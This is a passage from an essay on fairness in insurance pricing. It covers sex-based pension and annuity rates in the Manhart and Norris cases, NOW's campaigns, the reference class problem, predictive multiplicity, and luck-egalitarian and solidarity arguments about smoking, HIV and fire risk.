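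But the principle doesn't determine who counts as equal, since the 1,000 drivers count as equal risks until an insurer records the trait. Insurers also had reasons other than accuracy for leaving facts out. When Linda Lamel, a deputy superintendent at New York's insurance department, asked what information insurers had on alcoholic drivers, Walters answered that the obstacle was privacy.

The actuaries on the panel also recognized kinds of fairness other than actuarial fairness. Walters distinguished it from the fairness to individuals that civil rights law requires and from a broader social justice concerned with equal outcomes, and said each had its proper place. Trowbridge limited his principle to people who buy insurance voluntarily. When the law requires people to buy it, as with car insurance, he thought social acceptability mattered more. This matches the economic theory, in which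 insurers no longer risk driving low-risk customers away once those customers can't go without insurance.

Irving Plotkin, an audience member, applied the principle to race, asking whether actuaries should support racial rates if race reliably predicted cost. Ripps said "yes", he would argue for allowing them if the differences were statistically valid, but he believed that no such differences existed. He had said earlier that, outside the poorest groups, black and white people of similar social and economic standing had fairly similar death rates. His answer was consistent, but it based the case against racial rates on mortality data, which Julius Chappelle had refused to do in Massachusetts a century before.

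Jeanne Cullinan Ray, a lawyer for an insurance company, took a different view. She admitted that it seemed "somewhat illogical" to defend separate tables for men and women on actuarial grounds while rejecting separate tables for each race on social grounds. She attributed the difference largely to custom, since the industry and the public found racial tables repugnant but did not yet feel that way about tables based on sex. On her account, a rating factor had to be accurate, but public opinion decided which accurate factors insurers could use.

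Ripps also advised actuaries to avoid questions of causality in their public statements, partly because they had no training in such questions and partly because it was "strategically better". He said they should talk instead about the value of the protection customers receive and what restrictions would cost. His advice conflicted with a task force's view, presented by Lamel, that a rating factor needs a stronger connection to losses than correlation. The task force wanted factors that people could control, that had a clear causal link to losses, and that society found acceptable.

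But Lamel also criticised insurers by their own standard of accuracy. She cited a Stanford Research Institute estimate that even the most detailed car insurance plans explained only about 20% of the variation in expected losses between individuals, and she called for more accurate alternatives. An insurer could meet that objection by collecting more data. In *Actuarial Age*, Horan (2011) interprets activists' growing demands for more precise statistics, and their failure to win legislation, as a sign that arguments based on risk were displacing arguments based on rights.

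Congress did not pass the unisex bills. According to *Gendered Market Devices* (2024), no federal statute regulated how insurers in any part of the industry set rates until the Affordable Care Act barred health insurers from charging men and women different prices.

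## The dispute over sex-based rates: whose average applies to a person, 1978 to 1997

Campaigners who could not get unisex rates from Congress had more success in court, but only for employee benefits. In 1978 and 1983 the Supreme Court accepted that women live longer than men on average, but barred employers from using that average to set a woman's pension. When women's groups then sued insurance companies directly, they mostly failed. Both sides in these cases agreed that nobody can know how long one person will live or whether one driver will crash, but they disagreed about whose average to use instead.

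### Manhart and the extra contribution

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran a compulsory pension plan for about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. Men and women of the same age, seniority and salary received the same monthly pension. Because the average woman would collect it a few years longer, the department deducted 14.84% more from women's pay. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court cited one woman whose contributions, with interest, came to $18,171.40, while a comparable man would have contributed $12,843.53. The Court did not explain why this gap is wider than 14.84%.

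Marie Manhart and other employees had sued in 1973 under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate in pay against any individual because of sex. Neither side disputed the mortality figures. But many women die younger than the average man, and those women took home smaller paychecks without collecting the extra pension payments. The Court held that the Act protects individuals, so "even a true generalization about the class" did not justify charging each woman more.

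The department replied that equal contributions would force men to subsidise women. Assuming men and women earned the same on average, a single rate that raised the same total would have increased men's contributions by about 2.5% and cut women's by about 11%. The Court answered that group insurance always involves such subsidies. Healthy workers help pay for the treatment of sick ones, and single workers help pay for the pensions of married ones. The Court said "nothing more than habit" made one subsidy seem less fair than another. An older study had found that 20-year-old men could expect to live to 70.9 if married but 60.6 if divorced, yet the department based its surcharge on sex alone. It had also charged men and women equally for death benefits, which was unfair to women by its own reasoning.

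The Court added that a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a non-white baby, so an employer allowed to charge by sex could use the same argument to charge by race. It cited the nineteenth-century state bans on race-based life insurance rates and, like Julius Chappelle, accepted the death rates but rejected prices based on them. The Court called fairness between groups a policy question for the legislature, held that Congress had already answered it, and did not claim to have worked out which price was fair.

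Two U.S. Supreme Court justices dissented on this point. Chief Justice Warren Burger argued that an employer can find out whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy work, but can't find out when she will die. He thought employers should be free to use reliable statistics when nobody can tailor a plan to the individual. Justice Harry Blackmun had similar doubts but accepted the result. Their argument shows that a pension plan needs some average, but the department could have used one average for all 12,000 employees.

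Some groups supporting the department also warned of adverse selection, saying that men would leave a plan that charged men and women the same. The Court found no sign of this, although the department had been charging equal pension contributions since 1975. Economic theory predicts this result, because men could leave the plan only by leaving their jobs, and few people would do that to save a little on a pension.

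### The actuaries' brief

The Society of Actuaries and the American Academy of Actuaries sent the Court a joint brief. *The Manhart Case* (Grubbs, 1978) describes the brief as neutral, intended only to explain how pension plans used sex and how a ruling might affect them. Some actuaries feared that the Court would go beyond unequal contributions, which few plans still charged, and accidentally outlaw other common practices. The brief urged the Court to avoid "widespread and unintended adverse effects".

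In January 1978, seven members of the Society wrote to the Court to object that the brief was largely an expression of opinion and that the Society had not followed its own rules for publishing one. One of them, Daskais, argued in *Expression of Opinion by the Society* (1978) that people who select which facts are relevant to a dispute "cannot help but express an opinion" on it. The brief focused on people who choose whether to buy an annuity, a policy that pays an income for life. But the Los Angeles plan gave its members no such choice, and Daskais thought staff turnover and pay rises affected its costs much more than the difference between men's and women's lifespans did.

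Another signer, Arthur Anderson, objected to the brief's main thesis, that women live substantially longer than men if all other factors are identical. He pointed out that the same was true of healthy people compared with sick people. Among customers whom insurers accepted at standard rates, women's death rate was about 63% of men's, but some medical conditions raised the death rate to around five times the standard. Research presented in 1976 suggested that social class mattered at least as much as sex. Anderson thought the Court would have learned more from a comparison of these factors.

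The objectors complained that the brief's drafters had treated the difference between men and women as the relevant one. None of them said its mortality figures were wrong, so the dispute was over whether the question had been specified neutrally, not whether it had been answered neutrally. The drafters conceded in the brief that society may forbid a classification that works perfectly well for actuaries, and gave race as an example.

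### Norris and the limits of the rulings

The *Manhart* ruling left employers a way to keep using sex-based tables. They could set aside equal contributions for each employee and let retirees buy whatever pension they could get for the money on the open market. Arizona's voluntary savings plan for state employees came close to this. Employees saved part of their wages with a company on a state-approved list, and at retirement could take a lump sum, payments for a fixed period or an annuity. All the listed companies paid women smaller annuities than men.

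Nathalie Norris, who worked for the state's Department of Economic Security, was saving $199.50 a month. According to Time's *Equal premiums must buy equal retirement benefits*, she would have received $34 a month less than a man of her age who had saved the same amount, because the insurer expected her to live seven years longer. The companies' tables were based only on age and sex, not on smoking, weight or medical history.

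Arizona argued that men's and women's annuities were equal in value because women received smaller payments but lived longer on average. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court found this circular. An annuity's value depends on the probability that its owner will live to receive each payment. The annuities were equal in value only if a woman's probabilities came from a table of women, and the dispute was over whether an employer could use such a table. On a single table for everyone, a woman's annuity was worth less than a man's. The majority held that paying women smaller benefits for the same contributions was as unlawful as charging them more for the same benefits.

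Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters on this question, argued that Title VII's concern with individuals had little relevance to insurance. He reasoned that companies can predict deaths only in groups, and that sex is easy to verify, stable and clearly related to lifespan. Powell also warned that employers might stop offering annuities, since state law prevented Arizona from funding them itself and insurers generally did not sell unisex ones. The majority noted that the University of Minnesota had persuaded two insurers to use sex-neutral tables.

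The ruling applied only to employers, and only to benefits earned from contributions made after 1 August 1983. Insurers could still sell sex-based annuities directly to the public, so the same woman could be assigned one life expectancy for her workplace pension and another for an annuity she bought herself. Yohalem, in *The Norris Decision*, reports that TIAA-CREF, a large pension provider for universities, announced within five days that it would switch to mortality tables that combined men and women. Thirty-seven state pension plans already treated men and women alike, so only 13 had to change.

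### Two meanings of discrimination

The National Organization for Women (NOW) hoped to extend these victories to insurance that people bought for themselves. *Gendered Market Devices*, by the sociologist Greta Krippner, follows its campaign through the organisation's archives. NOW estimated that a woman who bought car, health, disability and life insurance and an annuity would pay $16,000 more over her lifetime than an otherwise identical man. Women generally paid less for life insurance, but NOW wanted sex removed from those prices too.

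In 1990 NOW's legal fund joined a case that Maryland's human rights commission had brought against the life insurer Equitable about 15 years earlier. NOW used "discrimination" to mean treating a woman differently because she is a woman, while insurers used it to mean charging different prices to people who cost the same to insure, or the same price to people who cost different amounts. If men and women differ in cost, separate prices are discriminatory by NOW's definition and a single price is discriminatory by the insurers' definition. Mortality tables therefore could not have settled the case.

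Each side also claimed to be defending the individual. Insurers said a rate that took sex into account used more information about a person than one that ignored it. NOW accepted that insurers had to price by groups, but wanted them to replace sex with facts such as weight, medical history and alcohol use.

Equitable told the court that it classified people by longevity, not sex, and would follow its data. It began studying other factors, including cholesterol, liver function, driving record and dangerous hobbies, and promised to drop sex if the gap between men and women became insignificant. NOW called this circular because Equitable first divided its customers by age, sex and smoking, and only then adjusted for other risks. NOW argued that data sorted this way could not show whether rates that ignored sex would be sound.

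The objection is partly right. Records sorted by sex are good evidence that men and women die at different rates, but they can't show how much of the gap would remain if an insurer knew more about each customer. To find out, Equitable needed to record other factors and test whether sex still improved its predictions. Insurers were slow to do this. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smokers' death rates were 60% higher than non-smokers', but Equitable did not classify customers by smoking until the 1980s.

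Krippner attributes insurers' reluctance to stop using sex as a rating factor partly to how they set prices. They grouped customers of the same age, sex and smoking status into classes, and by a rule of thumb, a class needed at least 10,000 people for a reliable estimate. Sex divides the population roughly in half, so it produces large classes. Lenders stopped using sex far more readily. Their credit scores added up separate points for each fact about an applicant, so they could replace one fact with another without rebuilding a system of classes.

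NOW's legal fund abandoned the Equitable case in 1997, after a Maryland court ruled that the state's equal rights amendment did not apply to insurers' rates. The court held that regulating insurers did not make their prices an act of the state, so it did not resolve the argument about data.

### Charging by distance instead of sex

NOW took a different approach to car insurance in Pennsylvania, where insurers charged young women less than young men but charged men and women over 25 the same. A legal ruling was about to end the difference for young drivers. In 1986 NOW's state branch tried to delay this change until insurers also began charging by miles driven. It cited a federal survey to argue that men drove about twice as far as women and had about twice as many accidents. NOW said insurers could measure mileage by reading odometers.

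The proposal puzzled NOW's allies and exasperated the state's insurance commissioner, who said that feminists wanted mileage as "a surrogate for gender". NOW replied that insurers had been using sex as a surrogate for mileage.

Suppose a pool of drivers contains 500 men and 500 women. Drivers of either sex make claims at a rate of 12% a year if they drive long distances and 4% if they drive short distances. Three-quarters of the men and a quarter of the women drive long distances.

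| Drivers | Number | Claims | Risk in one pool | Risk by sex | Risk by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, long distances | 375 | 45 | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Men, short distances | 125 | 5 | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Women, long distances | 125 | 15 | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| Women, short distances | 375 | 15 | 8% | 6% | 4% |

An insurer could rate a man who drives short distances as an 8% risk using the average for the whole pool, a 10% risk using the average for men, or a 4% risk using the average for short-distance drivers. Each figure is calibrated for its own group, since the pool of 1,000 drivers makes 80 claims, the 500 men make 50, and the 500 short-distance drivers make 20. If each claim costs 5,000, the man's premium could be 400, 500 or 200.

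Under sex-based rates, women pay 300 each. If the insurer drops sex, everyone pays 400, so women who drive short distances pay twice the 200 they cost the insurer. If it replaces sex with distance, as NOW proposed, women still pay 300 on average, but short-distance women pay 200 and long-distance women pay 600. The proposal would therefore have protected women as a group but made some women pay much more.

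Insurers objected that NOW's figures came from a government survey, not from their own customers. When they asked customers to estimate their future mileage, the answers did not show men driving twice as far as women, although the industry admitted that such estimates were unreliable. In 1988 Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court accepted that women on average drove less and had fewer accidents, but found that NOW had not linked these facts to insurers' actual losses. Insurers stopped using sex to set rates but did not start using mileage instead.

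It was reasonable to ask for evidence from the customers who would pay the new prices. But the state's insurance department also argued that insurers lacked the data to charge by actual mileage. NOW replied that, by that reasoning, regulators could never require insurers to use a new variable.

When NOW argued for rates based on mileage, it adopted the insurers' idea that people should pay what they cost to insure. In the example, that idea supports NOW's case against sex-based rates because knowing a driver's sex doesn't improve the insurer's prediction once it knows the distance driven. But if 5% of short-distance men and 3% of short-distance women made claims, the argument from cost would support charging them differently, while under the argument in *Manhart* an employer still could not do so.

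### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among the man's three figures the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of people whose past outcomes someone uses to estimate a probability for one person. The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated the problem in *The Logic of Chance* with an imaginary Englishman, John Smith, who had consumption. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. Both figures can be true, but they support opposite decisions about whether Smith should move there. Records of Englishmen with consumption would fit him better, but there may be very few, and his age, occupation and family history could narrow the class further.

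The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of the reference class problem affect other leading accounts of probability, not just the one that defines it as a frequency in a group. Ten years later the statistician Philip Dawid reviewed many ways of defining one person's risk and found the concept still elusive. Fröhlich and Williamson, who cite both, conclude that the choice of reference class is partly a moral one, because in insurance it determines who shares risks with whom.

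The same problem arose in the *Manhart* litigation. Manhart's supporters pointed out that one woman has different life expectancies as a woman, an American, a Southerner and a white person. Actuaries agreed that only groups have life expectancies, and concluded that pension plans had to use group averages. Manhart's supporters further concluded that someone had to choose which group to use.

In 1985 the legal scholar Kenneth Abraham wrote, "No one has a true expected loss," a sentence that Fröhlich and Williamson quote. This applies even to the short-distance man's expected loss of 200 (4% of 5,000), which a defender of accuracy might call his true one because distance causes the claims. The 4% is an average over short-distance drivers. Some of them use busy junctions at night and others use empty roads at noon, and an insurer that recorded this would divide them again. Some estimates can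 still be better than others, but on Abraham's view an insurer can't justify charging the man 500 by saying that he himself costs that much, because 500 is the average for men.

Frezal and Barry (2020), whose critique Fröhlich and Williamson also draw on, argue that an expected loss makes sense from the insurer's point of view but not from the individual's. A large insurer will pay out close to 200 per short-distance driver on average, but no single driver will ever cost 200. That is a good reason not to call 200 the driver's own cost, but the figure can still be useful to the driver, who can reasonably prefer a 4% chance of a crash to a 12% chance when deciding how far to drive.

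### When more information helps, and when equally good models disagree

The best reply in defense of accuracy is that some reference classes predict better than others, and anyone can measure the difference. If a claim counts as 1 and no claim as 0, the average squared error is 0.0736 when the insurer gives everyone 8%, 0.0732 when it forecasts by sex, and 0.0720 when it forecasts by distance. Forecasting by sex reduces the error slightly, while forecasting by distance reduces it four times as much. Using both is no better than using distance alone.

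This follows from a general rule. When an insurer divides its classes further and knows the true claim rate in each new class,

old error − new error = average of (new forecast − old forecast)²

A square is never negative, so in these conditions more information can't make forecasts worse on average, and it improves them whenever it changes any of them. Better forecasts are also worth money, because an insurer that knows how far people drive can win short-distance drivers from one that doesn't.

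Insurers' estimates of claim rates are unreliable when classes are small. Ten yes-or-no facts about a driver create 1,024 possible classes, and at 10,000 people per class, an insurer would need more than ten million customers to fill them. Statistical models reduce the number needed by assuming that similar people have similar risks, so the forecast for one driver still depends on the records of others. Fröhlich and Williamson argue that a neural network that appears to personalise a prediction is also generalising from a group, although neither the driver nor the insurer can easily see who is in it.

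Sometimes two reference classes predict equally well. Suppose one insurer in the example records sex, while another records whether people commute by car. Half the men and half the women commute. Commuters make claims at 10% and other drivers at 6%, so both insurers' forecasts have an error of 0.0732 and both are calibrated. Yet they disagree about half the drivers. The first insurer would estimate the risk of a man who doesn't commute at 10% and charge him 500, while the second would estimate it at 6% and charge him 300.

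Machine-learning researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied models that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend and found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one could give the opposite prediction from the best one for more than 17% of the defendants.

Pooling data can partly resolve such disagreements, which supports the defenders of accuracy. Suppose the two insurers pool their records and find that men who don't commute make claims at a rate of 8%. Both forecasts for this group were wrong, and both companies can correct them. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, proved a general version of this. If two models disagree substantially about many people, modelers can use the data on those people to show that at least one model is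 wrong and to improve it. Repeating the process eventually produces models that nearly agree about nearly everyone. Behzad and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tried the procedure on five standard datasets, including criminal justice and credit records, and found it effective.

The procedure works only if the disputed group is large enough. With 250 men who don't commute, chance typically moves their claim rate by about 1.7 percentage points, so a year's data could not reliably distinguish a rate of 8% from 6% or 10%, though data on 25,000 such men could.

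Even when the insurers agree on 8%, that figure is a group average rather than any one man's risk. If claims depend only on distance driven, the half of these men who drive long distances make claims at 12%, and the other half at 4%. An insurer that starts recording distance will have to replace the 8% for every one of them. Multicalibration, the subject of the 2026 paper on insurance pricing by Denuit and colleagues, has the same limit. It requires a model to be calibrated within many groups at once, and Fröhlich and Williamson note that this produces finer groups but still not individual probabilities.

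The insurers can also reach 8% only by combining sex with commuting. A rule like the one in *Manhart* would forbid that, so they would have to charge by commuting alone, which would raise the error from 0.0728 to 0.0732. Recording distance would lower the error to 0.0720 without using sex.

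## Who should bear bad luck: solidarity and luck egalitarianism, 1981 to 2025

Even if the insurers that disagreed about men who don't commute pooled their records and correctly agreed on every driver's expected loss, they would still have to decide what each driver pays. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several answers since the early 1980s. Most of these writers accept the insurers' figures and ask whose bad luck other people should help pay for.

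### Sharing chance and sharing risk

Sociologists of insurance distinguish chance solidarity from risk solidarity. In chance solidarity, people of equal predicted risk share their losses, so the lucky pay for the unlucky. In the first section's example, 500 drivers with the trait paid 700 each and 70 of them made claims. The 430 who made none contributed 301,000 of the 350,000 the insurer paid out. Risk solidarity is sharing among people of unequal predicted risk, so low-risk people pay part of the cost of high-risk people. Under the single price of 500, each driver without the trait paid 200 towards other people's expected losses.

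Some actuaries distinguish mutuality from solidarity. In *Mutuality and solidarity*, Wilkie uses "mutuality" for the arrangement in private insurance, where people share losses but each pays for the risk they bring to the pool. He uses "solidarity" only for schemes with any other payment rule, and considers compulsion essential to them.

The political scientist Deborah Stone thought insurers were wrong to treat only the first kind of sharing as fair. She argued in The American Prospect in 1990 that all insurance involves subsidies between customers, so insurers had no good reason to single out the subsidy from healthy people to sick ones as "forced". Insurers can fairly reply that a driver with the trait agrees to pay for unlucky drivers because he may turn out to be one of them, but a driver who knows she lacks the trait gets nothing comparable from a single price.

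Stone's stronger point was that the line between the two kinds of sharing moves as insurers learn more. The drivers' single price involved only chance solidarity before anyone recorded the trait, but it became a subsidy once the insurer could tell the halves apart. Stone expected that with enough accurate tests, insurers could almost eliminate risk-sharing, and each person would pay only for their own losses. When an insurer predicts better and prices accordingly, its customers therefore share less of one another's bad luck.

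Stone proposed mutual aid instead. Jost (2012), in *A Mutual Aid Society?*, recalls that her best-known article, from 1993, called mutual aid "the essence of community" in the face of sickness. She contrasted it with the principle that "each person should pay for his own risk". Insurers advertised that principle with a picture of a man high up on a steel frame, and asked readers who took no risks why they should pay for someone else's. Stone pointed out that the man was apparently working on an office building.

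She also doubted that insurers applied the principle evenly. Vietnam veterans had more accidents and died younger than other people, but she thought insurers did not dare charge war heroes more. She concluded that "uninsurable" describes a decision about whom to admit to a group, not a fact about the person.

Mutual aid needs accurate prediction too. Landes and Néron (2015), in *Public Insurance and Equality*, describe how state insurance in France, Britain and the United States replaced the unions and friendly societies through which workers had insured one another. The societies were replaced partly because they refused to use actuarial methods and partly because they had little money, especially in the 1930s. A pool that charges all members the same price must still predict its total costs, or it risks running out of money when members fall ill.

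### What actuarial fairness takes for granted

In 1987 Karen Clifford and Russel Iuculano, two representatives of the life insurance industry, argued that insurers have a responsibility to match each customer's premium to that customer's risk. They concluded that laws against testing applicants for HIV would make insurance less fair. In *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic* (1990), the philosopher Norman Daniels replied that "actuarially fair" can simply mean that a premium matches a risk, which is a statement about accuracy. To show that customers are entitled to such a premium, insurers must also assume that people may profit from any of their traits, including a low risk of disease. Daniels noted that hardly anyone accepts this assumption for race or sex, and that most countries reject it for health.

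Daniels then asked how much information actuarial fairness requires insurers to use. If people have a right to benefit from being low risks, insurers might have to develop new tests to identify low-risk people. A less demanding version would require insurers only to use every existing test. Daniels found that insurers did neither. They used information only when it was profitable, so customers benefited from some differences and not others. He thought this was arbitrary unless someone could show that insurance markets are a fair way of deciding which differences should count.

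Daniels also listed cases in which American law already overrode actuarial fairness, such as bans on redlining and pools that guaranteed cover to high-risk drivers. These cases show that lawmakers don't treat the principle as absolute, but it could still be true. Daniels himself said that a vote cannot settle a moral argument.

### Choice, circumstance and Dworkin's imaginary insurer

Luck egalitarianism offers a way to decide which differences should count. It treats inequalities as unjust when they come from unchosen circumstances and acceptable when they come from choice. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin supplied its main terms, option luck and brute luck, in a 1981 essay on equality of resources. *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* (Fleurbaey, 2007) explains that option luck is the outcome of a risk that a person should have foreseen and could have declined, such as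 a bet. All other luck, including being born with a disease, is brute luck.

Insurance connects luck and choice. If two people could equally well have insured their houses against fire and only one did, the other's loss after a fire is partly a matter of choice. But nobody can buy insurance before their own birth against inheriting a harmful gene. Dworkin therefore asked what insurance people would buy if they all had equal resources, knew how common each misfortune was, and faced the same chance of suffering it. He proposed that the state set taxes and compensation to roughly match the premiums and payouts of that imaginary insurance.

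Suppose 10 people in every 1,000 are born with a condition that costs 20,000 a year to treat. In Dworkin's imaginary market, full cover would cost each person 200 a year. If most people would buy it, the state can tax all 1,000 of them 200 and pay for the treatment of the 10. The imaginary insurer needs to know accurately how common the condition is in the population, but it mustn't base anyone's price on their own risk. Economists had already observed that risk-averse people who don't yet know their own risk would prefer a single price, and Dworkin made a similar thought experiment part of a theory of justice.

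However, his approach doesn't require insurers to charge everyone the same. An insurer could charge a person with the condition the full 20,000, and the state could reimburse that person. A luck egalitarian objects to leaving the person with the cost, but can accept either other policyholders or taxpayers paying it.

It is also not always clear which costs are unchosen. Genes are the easiest case because nobody chooses them, although a carrier who learns of a risk can sometimes reduce it. Smoking is a harder case. Dworkin suggested that sick smokers might be people who had gambled and lost. Stone replied that most smokers start young, under the influence of advertising, and that nicotine is addictive. Daniels cited research suggesting that genes help determine which smokers get cancer. A smoker with lung cancer may therefore have chosen to smoke and still have had worse brute luck than other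 smokers.

Driving raises a similar problem. Suppose the trait in the driver example is carelessness, and the insurer can't observe it but can raise the price for anyone who makes a claim. Of the 100 drivers who claim, 70 are careless and 30 are careful. The insurer therefore charges 30 careful drivers more, but not the 430 careless drivers who had no accident. Distance isn't always a choice either. Some people drive 14,000 miles a year because no bus goes to the hospital where they work.

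A home address can reflect both choice and circumstance, and ignoring unchosen facts doesn't reliably help disadvantaged people. In *Premium Justice*, Pantin (2025) imagines poor families in modest houses beside fire-prone land, and rich families who inherited mansions in a safer place. Suppose there are equal numbers of modest houses and mansions. Each modest house is worth 200,000 and has a 1% chance of burning down in a year, while each mansion is worth 2 million and has a 0.2% chance. An insurer could raise the same total in premiums in several ways.

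| Facts the insurer uses | Price for a modest house | Price for a mansion |
|---|---|---|
| Fire risk and value | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Neither | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Value only | 545 | 5,455 |

Forbidding the use of both facts would raise the poor families' premium by half, even though a luck egalitarian might be expected to favor the ban because neither group chose its circumstances. To help the poor families, the regulator would have to forbid the use of fire risk but allow the use of value, and to do that it would need to know in advance whom the rule is meant to benefit.

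A higher premium can make sense whether or not the policyholder deserves to pay it. *That's Not Fair*, a 2025 study of an insurance organisation set up by legislation, warns that subsidised premiums may leave people in high-risk areas less inclined to protect their property. This is a good argument for charging by fire risk when owners can clear brush or replace a roof, but a much weaker one when they can't afford a new roof or a move.

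### Smoking and HIV

How much control a person has over a risk is partly a factual question. Nicotine, for example, is more addictive than chocolate. But people must also decide how much control is enough to make someone responsible, and the history of smoking and HIV in insurance suggests they have decided this inconsistently.

Life insurers were slow to charge smokers more. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, actuarial evidence showed by the 1950s that non-smokers lived significantly longer than smokers. The Society of Actuaries' *Mortality of Smokers and Nonsmokers* (1964) records a panel that actuaries held on the subject in October 1963, with speakers from the American Cancer Society and the Council for Tobacco Research. After the US Surgeon General's report on smoking in January 1964, State Mutual, a Massachusetts company, offered non-smokers a discount. Within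 a year, non-smokers' policies made up 30% of its new individual life insurance sales, according to *An Insurance Company Perspective on Smoking* by Cowell, the company's own actuary.

Economic theory predicts that rivals would quickly copy such a successful discount, but most took more than a decade. ThinkAdvisor's *Rethinking Tobacco Use In Life Underwriting* (2006) dates life insurers' first prices based on cigarette smoking to the late 1970s. The federal health secretary wrote to Allstate around 1979 to ask whether its prices recognised non-smokers' lower mortality, as the company noted in an application for its own non-smokers' discount.

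Insurers may have had practical reasons for the delay, since they needed death records that separated smokers from nonsmokers, and applicants could lie. But attitudes mattered too. At a 1981 Society of Actuaries meeting, a speaker attributed the growing interest in smoking partly to the Surgeon General's reports and the published experience of State Mutual and others, and partly to public discussion of "that elusive thing labeled 'lifestyle'". These influences arrived together, so nobody can say how much each mattered. Still, most insurers left a major predictor out of their prices for years after the evidence was available.

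Once insurers began charging more for smoking, they kept widening the category. According to ThinkAdvisor, they moved from cigarettes to all smoked tobacco, then to all tobacco, and finally to nicotine replacement therapy. A former smoker who uses a nicotine patch may be a worse risk than someone who never smoked, so the higher price can be accurate. But it is hard to defend as a charge for choosing to smoke, since people use the patch to quit.

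Insurers acted much faster on HIV. A blood test for antibodies to the virus became available in 1985. Daniels cites a federal survey, published in 1988, in which 86% of commercial health insurers said they screened applicants for infection, and about half of all commercial insurers tested at least some applicants. Even before the test was available, some insurers had tried to identify gay men. One company sent its agents an "AIDS profile" with instructions to set aside applications from single men in jobs such as hairdressing, design and antique dealing.

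Insurers had a serious case for using the blood test. Stone reported that scientists expected at least 75% of people who tested positive to develop AIDS. A life insurer that already turned away people with leukaemia or emphysema could reasonably say it was treating HIV like any other deadly condition. Stone also acknowledged that the test let insurers replace guesses about sexuality with medical evidence.

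The judgements people made about blame are harder to defend. Daniels observed that attitudes to people with AIDS depended heavily on whether they seemed to be "innocent victims" or to have harmed themselves. But illness usually came many years after infection, so many people who were sick in 1990 had been infected before they could have known of the danger. Smokers had by then had 25 years of official warnings, yet Daniels found little enthusiasm for penalising them or people who played dangerous sports. If the test had been control over a known risk, people would have blamed smokers more. Daniels suspected that much of the talk of self-imposed risk hid racism and hostility to gay people and drug users.

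That is evidence about public opinion rather than how insurers calculated their premiums. Daniels's main argument against the insurers did not depend on their motives. He thought using sexual orientation would be wrong even if it predicted AIDS accurately, because gay men already faced discrimination and, without insurance, could also lose jobs and mortgages. He opposed HIV testing by insurers partly because it would discourage people from getting tested voluntarily, which would make the epidemic harder to control.

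### Objections to luck egalitarianism

Fleurbaey describes a motorcyclist who takes off his helmet for a moment to feel the wind, crashes, and needs an operation he can't afford. He chose the risk, so a strict luck egalitarian seems committed to letting him die. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson raised this kind of objection in 1999. She added that the theory insults the people it helps, because the state has to pity them for being inferior. Anderson and other relational egalitarians think equality should aim to let people live together as equals, without some dominating or looking down on others, rather than to correct for luck.

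Landes and Néron apply this criticism to public insurance. Luck egalitarians would compensate only for bad circumstances, but health insurance pays for both a skier's broken leg and an inherited disease. It also doesn't correct inequalities that existed before anyone got sick. Insurers take some account of responsibility, for instance by requiring smoke detectors or making customers pay part of each claim. But they don't refuse every claim that resulted from a choice, and few people would want them to. Landes and Néron conclude that luck egalitarianism can't fully explain or justify public insurance, and that relational equality offers better egalitarian reasons for it.

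Fleurbaey criticises the idea of option luck on different grounds. He argues that people may be responsible for the risks they take but never for how those risks turn out, because nobody controls their luck or has a taste for being unlucky. The motorcyclist chose to ride without a helmet, but he did not choose to crash, and other riders who did the same got home safely.

In one of Fleurbaey's examples, everyone starts with 40,000 after the state has evened out inheritances. Half the population keeps the money. The other half invests it, and three-quarters of the investors double their money while the rest lose everything. Dworkin's approach would leave the lucky investors with 80,000 and the unlucky ones with nothing. Under a rule Fleurbaey calls egalitarian equivalence, every investor ends up with the investors' average of 60,000, and those who didn't invest keep their 40,000. Fleurbaey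 compares this with Julian Le Grand's proposal that smokers as a group bear the average cost of smoking but insure one another against the luck of who gets sick.

This is close to what a risk-based premium does. If smokers pay a premium that matches their average costs, and everyone has full cover, the smokers who stay healthy pay for those who get sick. An egalitarian can therefore support both accurate prices for chosen risks and complete chance solidarity among the people who take them. They would still object to leaving anyone without cover, and Fleurbaey is more willing than most economists to make insurance compulsory.

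Fleurbaey also finds a flaw in Dworkin's imaginary insurance market. Sensible insurance buyers move money to the situations where it does them the most good, which are not always those where they are worst off. Suppose a person will have 5,000 to spend whether or not they become disabled, and faces an even chance of a disability that halves the satisfaction they get from any sum. If satisfaction rises with the square root of the amount spent, this person would use insurance at fair odds to have 8,000 if healthy and 2,000 if disabled. Redistribution that copied this choice would take 3,000 from each disabled person and give it to a healthy one.

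The problem doesn't arise when bad luck costs only money, as when thieves take something replaceable. It also matters less when a disability brings large bills, because money is then very useful to the disabled person. But Dworkin's method can give perverse results for misfortunes that reduce well-being without making money more useful. Accurate probabilities don't prevent this, since the person in the example knew the odds exactly.

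### Heath's limited right to classify

In *Reasonable restrictions on underwriting* (Heath, 2007), the philosopher Joseph Heath takes a middle position on risk-based premiums. He rejects the three main arguments that they are unjust. He also rejects the two main arguments in their defence, because these would give insurers more freedom than most other businesses have. He concludes that insurers have a limited right to classify people by risk, and that governments may make specific exceptions to protect other important social goods.

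Heath justifies public insurance on grounds of efficiency rather than equality. As Landes and Néron explain, he argues in later work that the state took over health insurance, pensions and unemployment benefits mainly because it handled problems such as adverse selection better than private companies could, partly by making everyone join. On this view, charging healthy and sick people the same for public health insurance can be justified without any theory about who deserves their health.

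Landes and Néron accept much of this but consider it incomplete. Efficiency may explain why a government should run an insurance scheme, but not how the scheme should treat its members. A compulsory scheme could keep everyone in the pool and still charge sick people more. Heath's limited right is incomplete in a similar way, because somebody must decide which social goods are important enough to justify an exception, and that decision can't be derived from loss data.

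### Pantin's egalitarian case for risk-based prices

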